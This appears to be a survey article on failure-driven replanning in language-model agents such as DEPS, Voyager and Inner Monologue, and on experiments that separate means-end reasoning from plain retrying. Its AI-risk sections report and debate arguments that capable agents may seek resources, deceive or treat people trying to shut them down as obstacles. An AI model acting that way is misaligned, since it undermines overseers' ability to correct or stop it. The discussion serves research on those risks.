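# Failure-driven replanning and self-explanation in language-model agents as evidence of flexible means-end reasoning

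## What failure-driven replanning is and why it matters

In failure-driven replanning, an AI agent responds to a failed step by making a new plan. The agents covered here make decisions using a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a step fails, the program around the model reports the failure to it. The model writes an explanation of what went wrong, then revises the plan, and the agent carries on. Researchers call this explanation a self-explanation, a reflection or a verbal diagnosis. The best-known early systems, Inner Monologue, DEPS, Voyager and Reflexion, date from 2022 and 2023. Coding agents now in wide use run much the same loop whenever a test fails.

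Failure-driven replanning is of particular interest to people who study AI risk. An agent that finds a way around an obstacle appears to be doing flexible means-end reasoning, which means choosing actions for their expected outcomes and choosing others when those stop working. Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning produces this kind of reasoning. Researchers also disagree about whether replanning agents reason this way or only try again with better hints.

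### Getting iron ore

In the video game Minecraft, players mine raw materials and craft them into tools, and some materials can only be mined with certain tools. To mine iron ore, a player needs a stone pickaxe. Making one takes three cobblestones, two sticks and a crafting table to build it on, and mining the cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe. An agent that tries to mine iron ore with its bare hands gets no ore.

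Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, use this case as a worked example for their system, DEPS. The system has a planner and a controller. The planner is a language model, and it breaks the task into subgoals, the intermediate results that the agent needs before it can reach the final goal. The controller is a separate network that carries out one subgoal at a time, moving and digging in the game. Around both runs the scaffold, ordinary software that calls the language model, hands it feedback and stores its notes. With the iron ore, the loop goes like this:

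1. **Act.** The plan's next subgoal is to mine one iron ore, with no tool. The controller tries.
2. **Receive feedback.** A success check, in DEPS a program that watches the inventory, finds no ore there. The scaffold puts the game's data into words: this step failed, and the inventory is empty.
3. **Explain the failure.** The language model writes that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe, that the agent has none, and that it should craft one first.
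4. **Revise the plan.** The language model writes a new list of subgoals, in which wood, sticks, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone and a stone pickaxe all come before the ore.
5. **Act again.** The controller starts on the new list, and the next failure sets off the loop once more.

So the language model writes the first plan, the explanation and the revised plan. The controller does the acting. The scaffold does the rest: it notices the failure, words the report, keeps the record of earlier rounds and calls the model again. Wang and colleagues write the middle of the loop as

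$$p_t = \mathrm{CONCAT}(p_{t-1}, d_t, e_t), \qquad P_t = f_{\mathrm{LM}}(p_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the description of the failure at round $t$, $e_t$ the explanation, $p_t$ the prompt (the text that the model reads) and $P_t$ the new plan. In words, the scaffold pastes the description and the explanation onto the end of the old prompt, and the model reads the whole thing and writes a plan. No weight in the network changes. A diagnosis can influence the plan only as text that the model reads before it writes. The prompt also has a maximum length, which limited DEPS to seven or eight rounds when it used Codex, the OpenAI model that did its planning in Minecraft.

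The researchers wrote the explanation about iron ore into the prompt as an example of a good one. The model wrote similar repairs itself in their log of a run to get a diamond. Its plan sent the controller to mine the diamond with a stone pickaxe. After this failed, the model wrote that diamonds need an iron pickaxe, and put getting iron ore, smelting it and making an iron pickaxe before mining the diamond. The run took seven revised plans, several of which fixed small miscounts, such as having six cobblestones for a furnace that needs eight.

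When a step fails, an agent can retry it without asking why it failed, or it can replan by changing the remaining subgoals or their order. Retrying makes sense when the agent has the right tool. In Minecraft, for example, the DEPS controller obtained one iron ore with a stone pickaxe in 40% of its attempts. It obtained a diamond with a stone pickaxe in 0% of its attempts because the game does not allow it, so only replanning can help in that case.

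How much the model has to work out for itself depends on the feedback, which at one extreme is only the word "failed". DEPS feedback gives the failed step and the inventory, and the model has to supply the rule that links them. Voyager, another Minecraft agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *VOYAGER*), can give its model much more detailed feedback. The model learns from one message that the agent cannot make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more iron ingots, which is already most of a diagnosis. Voyager also passes on error messages from the code interpreter, and a second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and suggests what to do next.

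### Trained policies and prompted planners

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of action $a$ given input $x$. The rule is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Imitation learning, the method behind the DEPS controller, trains the network to copy recorded demonstrations instead.

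If a policy was trained by reinforcement learning to mine iron in worlds where it always started with a stone pickaxe, its training did not prepare it for starting without one. Its weights still produce an action, but that action may be to keep hitting the rock. Fixing this usually takes more training, often thousands of further attempts. A prompted language model can be told in a sentence that the pickaxe is missing, and its next output can change immediately, without any change to its weights.

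The contrast is not sharp. A language model is also a policy under the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, because it maps an input to a distribution over outputs. Developers also train current language models with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text. A policy that doesn't use language may still carry memory from one moment to the next, or may have learned to plan within its own network. Knowing how an agent was trained is therefore not enough to tell how it behaves when its usual route is blocked, so researchers have to test this with experiments.

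### Why it bears on AI risk

Replanning is linked to AI risk through instrumental convergence. Some things, such as continued existence, better technology and more resources, help with nearly every final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to recognise this and pursue them whatever it finally wants. Later writers still quote Bostrom's statement of this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and holds that in principle it can go with more or less any final goal. Replanning closely fits Bostrom's further point that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing but will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

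The Minecraft agent does this on a small scale. It adds a pickaxe to its plan and later drops it, while iron ore remains the goal. The worry is about the same skill in a wider world, where resources and influence give an agent many ways to reach a goal. An agent that cannot finish a job with the computing power it has might look for more, or try to persuade someone to grant it. Everitt and colleagues count resource acquisition, deception and power-seeking among the convergent subgoals in accounts of how AI could do harm. They call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means towards a longer-term goal.

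Philosophers have questioned whether agents will pursue something just because it would help them reach a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all of them to one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but the claim may predict little because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its final goals. Tarsney finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Replanning experiments do not address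 this part of the dispute, because an agent that can find a pickaxe has shown some skill at finding means, but not that it will use every means it finds.

Cases of failure-driven replanning bear on an objection from earlier in the argument, that training gives a network learned habits and nothing that works backwards from an outcome. Psychologists make the same distinction in people. As Everitt and colleagues summarise it, habitual behaviour runs automatically and responds little to the value of the goal, while in goal-directed behaviour people select actions by their outcomes. An agent that acts from habit gathers resources in situations where training rewarded gathering them, and if its route is blocked, it fails or repeats itself.

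One contributor to the online discussion *Against Instrumental Convergence* replies that powerful reinforcement learners should benefit a great deal from reasoning about consequences. When a task is too varied for a lookup table, an agent that understands causes can learn more from the same data and collect more reward. This argument concerns what would help a learner, so it doesn't establish what any actual training run has produced. A language-model agent that recovers from failure looks like an observed case of such reasoning, though in a system that learned mostly from human text. Its success would show that some trained networks reason towards outcomes, but not that reward alone produces this ability.

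### A given goal and a goal of one's own

A system could reason very flexibly towards a goal that somebody gives it and still have no lasting goals of its own, meaning goals it would keep pursuing after the task ended or the instructions changed. Discussions of failure-driven replanning often treat the two as a single question.

Neither DEPS nor Voyager requires the model itself to maintain a goal. In DEPS, the user supplies the goal, and after every failure the scaffold restates it in the request for a new plan ("re-plan the task", followed by the task's name). Part of what looks like persistence is therefore ordinary software resending a line of text. Voyager is a slightly less clear case because GPT-4 proposes the tasks, but it does so under a standing instruction from the researchers to discover as many diverse things as possible, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent gets another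 task.

Evidence of failure-driven replanning bears on one objection to the risk argument, the objection from habit, which denies that models reason flexibly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a different objection in a January 2026 essay quoted in the LessWrong post *on the adolescence of technology*. He rejects the assumption that a model must be fixed on a single narrow goal, and says that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from their training on human writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the risk argument, answers that it never involved such a fixation, even in the stock example of a machine that maximises paperclips. Evidence that agents replan after failures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about models' motivations.

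An AI system doesn't need a goal of its own to do harm; it can do harm while pursuing a goal it was given. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad put this proposal to GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would act in the middle of a task. But Thorstad is right that the risk depends on whether the system gives weight to anything besides the goal when it searches for means.

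### Rival readings of a recovery

Suppose the agent now comes back with its iron ore. One may say that it reasoned, meaning that the model inferred from the failure that some condition was missing, worked out which one, and added the pickaxe to the plan because a pickaxe would make the ore obtainable. On this account, it would have added something different if another condition had been missing.

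One could also say that the agent retried with better hints. The DEPS explainer's prompt already contains the sentence about iron ore and stone pickaxes, so a model that meets this exact failure can copy it. The planner's prompt includes a complete worked example of repairing a plan for another tool, a stone sword. When the feedback names the missing item, the model only has to repeat the name. Each new round also gives an unreliable controller another attempt, and some attempts succeed by luck.

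A sceptic can also say that the new plan is a recipe the model remembers from its training text. Wang and colleagues say that their planner needs exposure to a large amount of text about Minecraft, which is plentiful on the internet. When they gave the open model LLaMA2-13B extra training on such text, DEPS made a stone pickaxe in 80% of its runs, compared with 50% using the much larger LLaMA2-70B without extra training. A defender can answer that any means-end reasoner has to get its facts from somewhere, and that a cook who remembers a recipe still follows each step in order to make the dish.

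A small experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for both sides. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. As long as there is a door, an agent that fetches the key to open it looks the same as one that is drawn to keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show how an agent represents and pursues its objectives, so researchers must also examine the network's internal activity.

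## Theory: how to tell flexible means-end reasoning from retrying

An agent that gets past an obstacle may have worked out a way round it or kept trying until something worked. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use the behavioural-science term "equifinality" for cases like this, where different processes lead to the same result. In their example, two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

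They also describe a case from robotics. Raffin and colleagues compared walking policies trained by reinforcement learning with simple oscillators, which move the legs in a fixed rhythm without using sensor input. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got much worse, while the oscillators kept working. The original scores could not have shown which controllers were reacting to their surroundings.

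A replanning agent's success rate is equally weak evidence of how it recovered. To find out, researchers need situations in which an agent that reasons about outcomes would act differently from one that only retries. They can draw such situations from early AI programs, experiments on rats and causal models of agents.

### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave an early and influential account of reasoning from ends to means in the General Problem Solver, a program they developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. The program finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces it. If the action requires a condition that isn't met, meeting it becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to that subgoal.

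Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and a car can do that, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so contacting the shop becomes a subgoal. Phoning the shop makes sense only as a step toward getting the battery, starting the car, and taking the child to school.

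Getting iron ore in Minecraft has the same structure, because the agent makes each tool to reach the next material. By Newell and Simon's standard, a recovery is means-ends reasoning if the agent adds a step because it removes a particular difference. Newell and Simon could check this by reading their program. A language model's plan shows only the steps, and a recipe copied from a Minecraft guide would list the same steps in the same order.

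### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists cannot directly inspect how a rat chooses its actions, so they developed a test that needs only its behaviour. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others acquired an aversion to the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. A follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so general queasiness does not explain the difference.

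The lever delivered no food during the test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that a test with food would have allowed new learning. A rat acting purely from habit could then have slowed down after a few helpings of food it disliked. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never received food they disliked after pressing the lever, so they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

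Researchers still use the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank their fill for 45 minutes of either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had earned with it.

A second test, contingency degradation, changes what the action achieves but not the value of the reward. The experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal presses the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how animals then press less, which suggests that they track what pressing brings about. The two tests roughly match Heyes and Dickinson's two conditions for goal-directed action, which *GOALIATH* summarises. The agent must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome and that it wants the outcome.

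Dickinson found that extended training can make an activity independent of its outcome, turning a goal-directed action into a habit, so behaviour that passes a test of goal-directedness may fail it later. Dickinson argued that this happens because the animal no longer experiences its performance and the results varying together. It is less certain how often actions become habits, since many of the studies covered in *Expected Value of Control* found that they did not, even after extensive training. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that psychologists have no established test that positively identifies a habit. An animal that keeps pressing after the outcome has changed may be acting from habit, or it may not have grasped the change.

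Both tests also work for replanning agents. For devaluation, suppose a Minecraft agent is halfway through making a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore when the user says coal will do instead. Coal requires only a wooden pickaxe. An agent that chooses its steps for their outcomes should drop the stone pickaxe, while an agent running through a stored recipe may finish making it. The test is fair only if the language model itself abandons the old plan. If the scaffold deletes the plan, the experiment tests the scaffold rather than the model.

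The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues resembles contingency degradation, because removing the door breaks the link between fetching the key and reaching the goal. They also built grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key. So the key drew the model towards one route without helping it. Mirroring or rotating the grids did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was at least not relying on one familiar layout.

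A further problem with language models is that their training text includes descriptions of the behaviour researchers are testing for. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examined an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of traumatic events and fell after it was given a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person's score would change after reading the same texts. All three predictions matched GPT-4's changes in direction and size. The experiment therefore could not distinguish an anxiety-like state from a likely continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber note that the match does not rule out such a state, since a model that had one would give the same answers. None of the 43 studies they audited had ruled out text continuation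 as the explanation.

A similar check would work for replanning. Researchers could give another model the goal and the starting inventory, without mentioning any failure, and ask it for a plan. If that model's first plan is to make a stone pickaxe before mining the ore, anyone who knows Minecraft could have written the agent's repaired plan. The recovery would be poor evidence that the agent had worked anything out from the failure.

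### Systems that would act differently in a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a general definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

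Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

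and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone changes $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The chances swap, and a mouse that acts for the sake of cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put and the ice changes, so that $p$ is 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

If both things change, going right is the best choice again, with a 70% chance of cheese, so a mouse that understands both changes does what it did at the start. Researchers therefore can't measure flexibility by counting how often an agent changes its behaviour when the world changes. They have to work out the best action in each version of the world and compare the agent's choice with it.

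The mouse also has to know about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse will go right whether or not it was acting to get the cheese. A replanning agent often gets this information from the failure report, which shows that an action doesn't have the expected effect.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to systems that are harder to classify, such as a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on operating it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent. But the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.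 The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

A language-model agent also runs on frozen weights, so whether a new plan counts as adapting depends on what we mean by its policy. The network's mapping from text to output stays fixed, but the agent's plan can change. For questions about replanning, it makes more sense to look at the plan. By that standard, a trained policy without language can also count as adapting if it has a memory and adjusts its behaviour within a task.

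The definition covers more than means-end reasoning. It also includes a mouse that needs hundreds of runs on the ice before it changes direction and a policy that developers retrain, since both adapt to the consequences of their actions. Some replanning looks like reasoning because the agent changes course after one informative failure. A single recovery cannot establish even that the agent adapts to the consequences of its actions, because it happens in only one version of the world. An experimenter would need at least two versions, such as one in which the agent failed because it had no pickaxe and one in which it had a pickaxe but could not reach the ore. If the agent receives only the message "failed" both times but can look around, its repairs should differ.

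### Recovery and wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) draws the larger conclusion in its title from how systems recover from setbacks. The post answers people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those worried about AI agents would change their minds. Soares starts from the fact that long real-world tasks run into obstacles nobody foresaw. To succeed, a system has to deal with each obstacle and then return to the same target, because a system that switched targets after each setback would rarely finish anything.

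Soares calls this observable persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. On this definition, the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to want things should grow together. Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one developers trained for or users asked for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but humans invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles and has the wrong target would treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

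The best reply, in the discussion under the post, is that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A prompted language model already suggests ways round obstacles, and a scaffold can turn its suggestions into actions. By Soares's definition such a system wants things, but anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger sense, in which a want is a goal that people cannot readily control or test for. Defenders of the post answered that a controllable want is still a want, and that whether future systems' wants will stay controllable is a separate question.

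Another objection uses a chess program, which Soares treats as having a limited kind of want because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. The critic points out that the program does nothing if somebody flips the board over, so it handles obstacles only within the game. This doesn't refute Soares's definition, which refers to "a wide variety of obstacles", but it shows that meeting the definition depends heavily on how varied the obstacles are. An agent that recovers from missing tools in Minecraft, for example, has shown persistence against one kind of obstacle.

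Commenters also disagreed about where to draw the boundary of the system. If a scaffold calls a language model at every step to choose the next action, the whole arrangement can pursue a target for days even if the model itself only answers questions. Soares had replied to a similar point elsewhere that the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to make a complete plan beforehand, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Critics accepted this but saw no reason why the reasoning part should have any long-term goal of its own, since the scaffold can call it again.

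A later review of the post calls its main insight correct but familiar, and describes three ways such systems might still be safe. An AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and give priority to integrity when the two conflict. Developers might limit the AI's want to finish its task so that it doesn't lead to resisting people. Or they could avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals without human involvement.

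Some evidence links adaptability to success at complex tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes small tests of skills such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and more capable models would probably do better on both tests regardless of what they wanted.

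### Replanning before language models

AI systems could recover from failures decades before they could write about them. In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described how Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could store a plan with the conditions each step needed. As the robot moved, its software checked which part of the plan still applied. It could skip a step that had become unnecessary, repeat one that had failed, or request a new plan.

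Kristian Hammond's CHEF, from the 1980s, also explained its failures. CHEF planned recipes by adapting old ones, and a simulation showed how the dish would turn out. When it stir-fried beef and broccoli together, the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced this to the liquid from the beef, changed the recipe to cook the two separately, and used the explanation to anticipate the problem in later recipes. To do this, it relied on causal rules that Hammond had written. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha (2010) built a goal-driven autonomy agent for a naval simulation. The agent compared events with its expectations, explained any discrepancy and could then adopt a new goal.

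Recovery doesn't even require an explanation, as Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) showed in *FF-Replan* with a much simpler program. They designed it for problems in which actions have uncertain effects, such as stacking blocks with a hand that sometimes drops them. The original version of FF-Replan plans as if every action will have its most likely effect, so picking up a block always works. A standard planner called FF then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If something happens that isn't in the plan, such as a block falling, the program plans again from the new state.

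FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004. Most other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. For a later version, Yoon and colleagues turned each possible effect of an action into a separate action, so the planner could plan as though it decided whether a block fell. They ran this version unofficially on the problems from the 2006 competition, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine kinds of problem.

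The program does badly when a mistake is irreversible. In one set of problems, blocks can explode and ruin the task. The original version ignores the explosion because it is not the most likely effect, and the later version can choose the action in which nothing explodes. Both failed most of their trials on the 2004 problems. The later version did much better in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues found that the newer problems were significantly easier because considering the explosion mattered less. They suggested that designers of future competitions use a replanner to help choose the problems. The same precaution would help in tests of language-model agents, because a benchmark is a poor test of diagnosis if a program can recover from most of its failures without diagnosing them.

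FF-Replan reasons from ends to means in Newell and Simon's sense, because it searches for actions whose effects lead to the goal, but people wrote the descriptions of those effects. If picking up blocks stopped working, the program would keep planning to pick them up, because nothing it observes changes its description of the actions. Language-model agents don't need a hand-written description, and in principle they can revise their predictions about what an action does.

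### How much retrying achieves by itself

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts all fail is $0.7^4$, or about 24%, so the agent completes the task within four attempts about 76% of the time without learning from its failures. If an experiment found that success rose from 30% to 76% after three rounds of written reflection, the reflections might have contributed nothing.

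Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Suppose instead that half of the tasks have a 60% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. The first attempt still succeeds 30% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, 70 fail, and 50 of those were impossible. A second attempt at all 70 completes 60% of the other 20, which is 12 successes, or 17%.

| Attempt | Every task has a 30% chance: success on this attempt, given earlier failures | Total completed | Half have a 60% chance, half have none: success on this attempt, given earlier failures | Total completed |
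|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 8% | 47% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 4% | 49% |

An agent might succeed on 30% of its first attempts, write a diagnosis after each failure, and then succeed on 25% of its second attempts. Whether the diagnosis helped depends on how often plain retrying would have succeeded. If the tasks are a mixture of possible and impossible ones, plain retrying would have succeeded only 17% of the time, so the diagnosis helped, but if every task has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, it did harm. The agent's results alone don't show which is the case.

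Researchers can tell flexible means-end reasoning from retrying with a matched comparison, in which another copy of the agent retries the same tasks without a diagnosis. Both copies should get the same number of attempts or the same amount of computation. The choice matters because writing and reading a diagnosis takes computation that could have been used for more attempts. If a round with a diagnosis uses twice as much computation as a plain attempt, the fair comparison for four such rounds is eight plain attempts. If each plain attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed 94% of the time.

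The most informative failures are those that repetition cannot fix, like the DEPS controller's attempts to mine a diamond with a stone pickaxe. A model can still get past them by luck, since a second plan written from scratch may happen to include the iron pickaxe it left out of the first. The plain-retry copy must therefore also be allowed to write new plans.

### Four responses to a failed step

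An agent that fails to mine iron ore with its bare hands can respond in ways that demand more or less reasoning.

| Response | What the agent does about the iron ore | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | It sends the controller to dig at the ore again. | Chance in carrying out the step |
| Sampling another plan | It asks the model for a new plan without passing on anything about the failure. | Chance in planning, and whatever the model knows about Minecraft |
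| Following a message | It reads that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and adds one to the plan. | Feedback that names the cause |
| Inferring and substituting | It reads only "failed", checks its inventory and concludes that it lacks the right tool. It finds no stone nearby, so it takes a pickaxe from a village chest. | Knowledge of what the step requires and of what else would meet the requirement |

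Repeating a plan and sampling another are both retries, because neither uses information about the cause of the failure. Following a message can still involve some means-end reasoning. An agent told that it needs a stone pickaxe has to work out how to get one, which in Minecraft means making several other things first. But the message already contains the diagnosis, so success after it cannot show that the agent can diagnose failures. DEPS falls between following and inferring, because the model must supply the rule missing from the feedback.

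Inferring the cause of a failure and finding an alternative are separate skills. An agent may correctly conclude that it lacks a pickaxe but not know where else to get one. FF-Replan, by contrast, can find a new plan from whatever state it ends up in without working out why the last plan failed. An experiment should therefore score the diagnosis and the new plan separately.

Cherep and colleagues cite a principle from the study of animal behaviour, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that nobody should attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Applied to replanning, this means assuming that an agent only sampled another plan unless the evidence shows that it used the feedback. They also cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning that failing to find an ability in an animal does not prove that the animal lacks it. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues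 argue that a language-model agent may pursue a goal and still fail because the task is beyond its abilities.

### Observations that would support each reading

A long dispute in psychology shows what sort of observation can separate two explanations of the same behaviour. As Schulz and Scheuber recount, Seligman and Maier found that dogs often failed to escape from shocks after receiving earlier shocks they could not control. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both explanations fitted decades of experiments. Amat and colleagues then silenced a brain region in rats while the animals were stopping shocks by turning a wheel. If passivity had to be learned, these rats should not have been passive the next day,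 because they had been in control. They were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

For replanning, the simplest such intervention is to replace the agent's explanation of a failure with one of similar length and style from a different failure. If the agent recovers just as often, the content of its own explanation did not matter, and the recoveries were probably retries. The same conclusion would follow if a copy of the agent without any diagnosis did equally well with the same computation, or if success rose with the number of attempts at the rate that chance predicts.

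An agent that depends on hints should do well when it is told that it lacks a pickaxe and much worse when it is told only that it failed, even though it can still check its inventory. It should also follow false hints, for example by making a shovel when it is wrongly told that a missing shovel caused the failure. An agent that checks hints against what it sees and knows may notice the mistake.

An agent that relies on remembered recipes should show a different pattern. It would recover from familiar failures however the feedback was worded, and a second model that wasn't told about the failure would write much the same plan. The agent might carry on with steps that no longer served a purpose, such as making the stone pickaxe after the user has asked for coal. It would also struggle when the world differed from the text it had learned from, for instance in a modified game where iron ore requires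 a wooden shovel.

The case for means-end reasoning would be strongest in that modified game. Told only that its attempt had failed, the agent would have to give up the stone pickaxe, test other tools until it found that the shovel works, and then plan for a shovel whenever it needed iron. It should do this in fewer attempts than a copy that picks tools at random, and it should go back to the pickaxe once the researchers restore the old rule and the shovel stops working.

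## System demonstrations: replanning after a failed subgoal in Inner Monologue and DEPS

Researchers built the early replanning agents to finish more tasks, and mostly evaluated them by comparing success rates with and without feedback. This comparison cannot distinguish reasoning about a failure from trying again. For Inner Monologue and DEPS, the prompts, appendices and logs are more useful for telling the two apart than the headline results are.

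### Feedback in Inner Monologue

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, connected language models to a simulated robot arm, a real arm at a table and a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. In all three, the language model planned by choosing one short skill at a time, such as picking up a can, and a separate controller carried it out. The scaffold then added text about the result to the prompt, and the model chose the next skill based on the whole record. The models got no extra training for this, only worked examples in the prompt. The model that planned for the two arms had 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

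The main experiments used three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the model reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the last skill worked, for example "success: no" | A trained classifier that compares images from before and after (kitchen), or a check of object positions (both arms) |
| Object | A list of objects in view; in the real stacking task, also those that have dropped out of sight | A person (kitchen), a recognition model (real arm) or the simulator's own data |
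| Scene | Which goal conditions now hold, for example that the yellow block is in the top left corner | A script in the simulator, which checks conditions that the language model wrote down at the start |

None of these lines gives the cause of a failure. The model may be able to infer the cause, for instance if the drink it tried to pick up is not on the list of objects. In the kitchen, people typed that list because the researchers wanted to know what very accurate recognition would contribute. The better of the two automatic recognisers they tried missed 28% of the objects.

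### A real arm with unsteady aim

The real arm had two tasks. In one, it had to finish a stack of three blocks. Two were already stacked, so the camera saw only two of the three blocks at the start. In the other, it had to sort toy fruits and bottles onto separate plates. The researchers added random errors to the arm's movements to make it miss more often, and ran each version of the system ten times on each task.

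A language model that saw the list of objects only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. When the model received an updated object list and success feedback after every step, it succeeded in 90% of runs, completing all ten stacking runs and eight of the ten sorting runs. The success rate was 45% with object feedback alone and 40% with success feedback alone.

Huang and colleagues found that the weaker versions left hidden objects out of their plans when they had no fresh object lists, and didn't repeat a missed grab when they had no success feedback. Adding success feedback to object feedback therefore doubled the success rate mainly by signalling when to retry. The retry itself was already in the prompt, where every failed move in the worked examples for this arm is followed by the same move again. In one example, the robot needs three attempts to get a marker into a bowl. Repeating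 the move was a sensible response to random error, but it didn't require any understanding of why the grab had missed.

The object lists are a little more interesting because they can require the model to replan on new information. When the arm lifts a block and uncovers another, the model has to fit the new block into its plan, though it has no failure to diagnose.

### People interfering with a kitchen robot

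In the kitchen, the researchers compared Inner Monologue with SayCan, an earlier Google system that it builds on. SayCan chooses each skill by combining the language model's estimate of how well the skill fits the instruction with a trained estimate of whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. The language model gets no feedback on how earlier steps went. The instructions included "put a coke in the top drawer" and a request to bring something to clean up a spill. In some of the 120 trials, people interfered while the robot was acting and made a skill fail.

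| Tasks | SayCan | With success feedback | With success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Fetching and carrying | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking up objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and carrying, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
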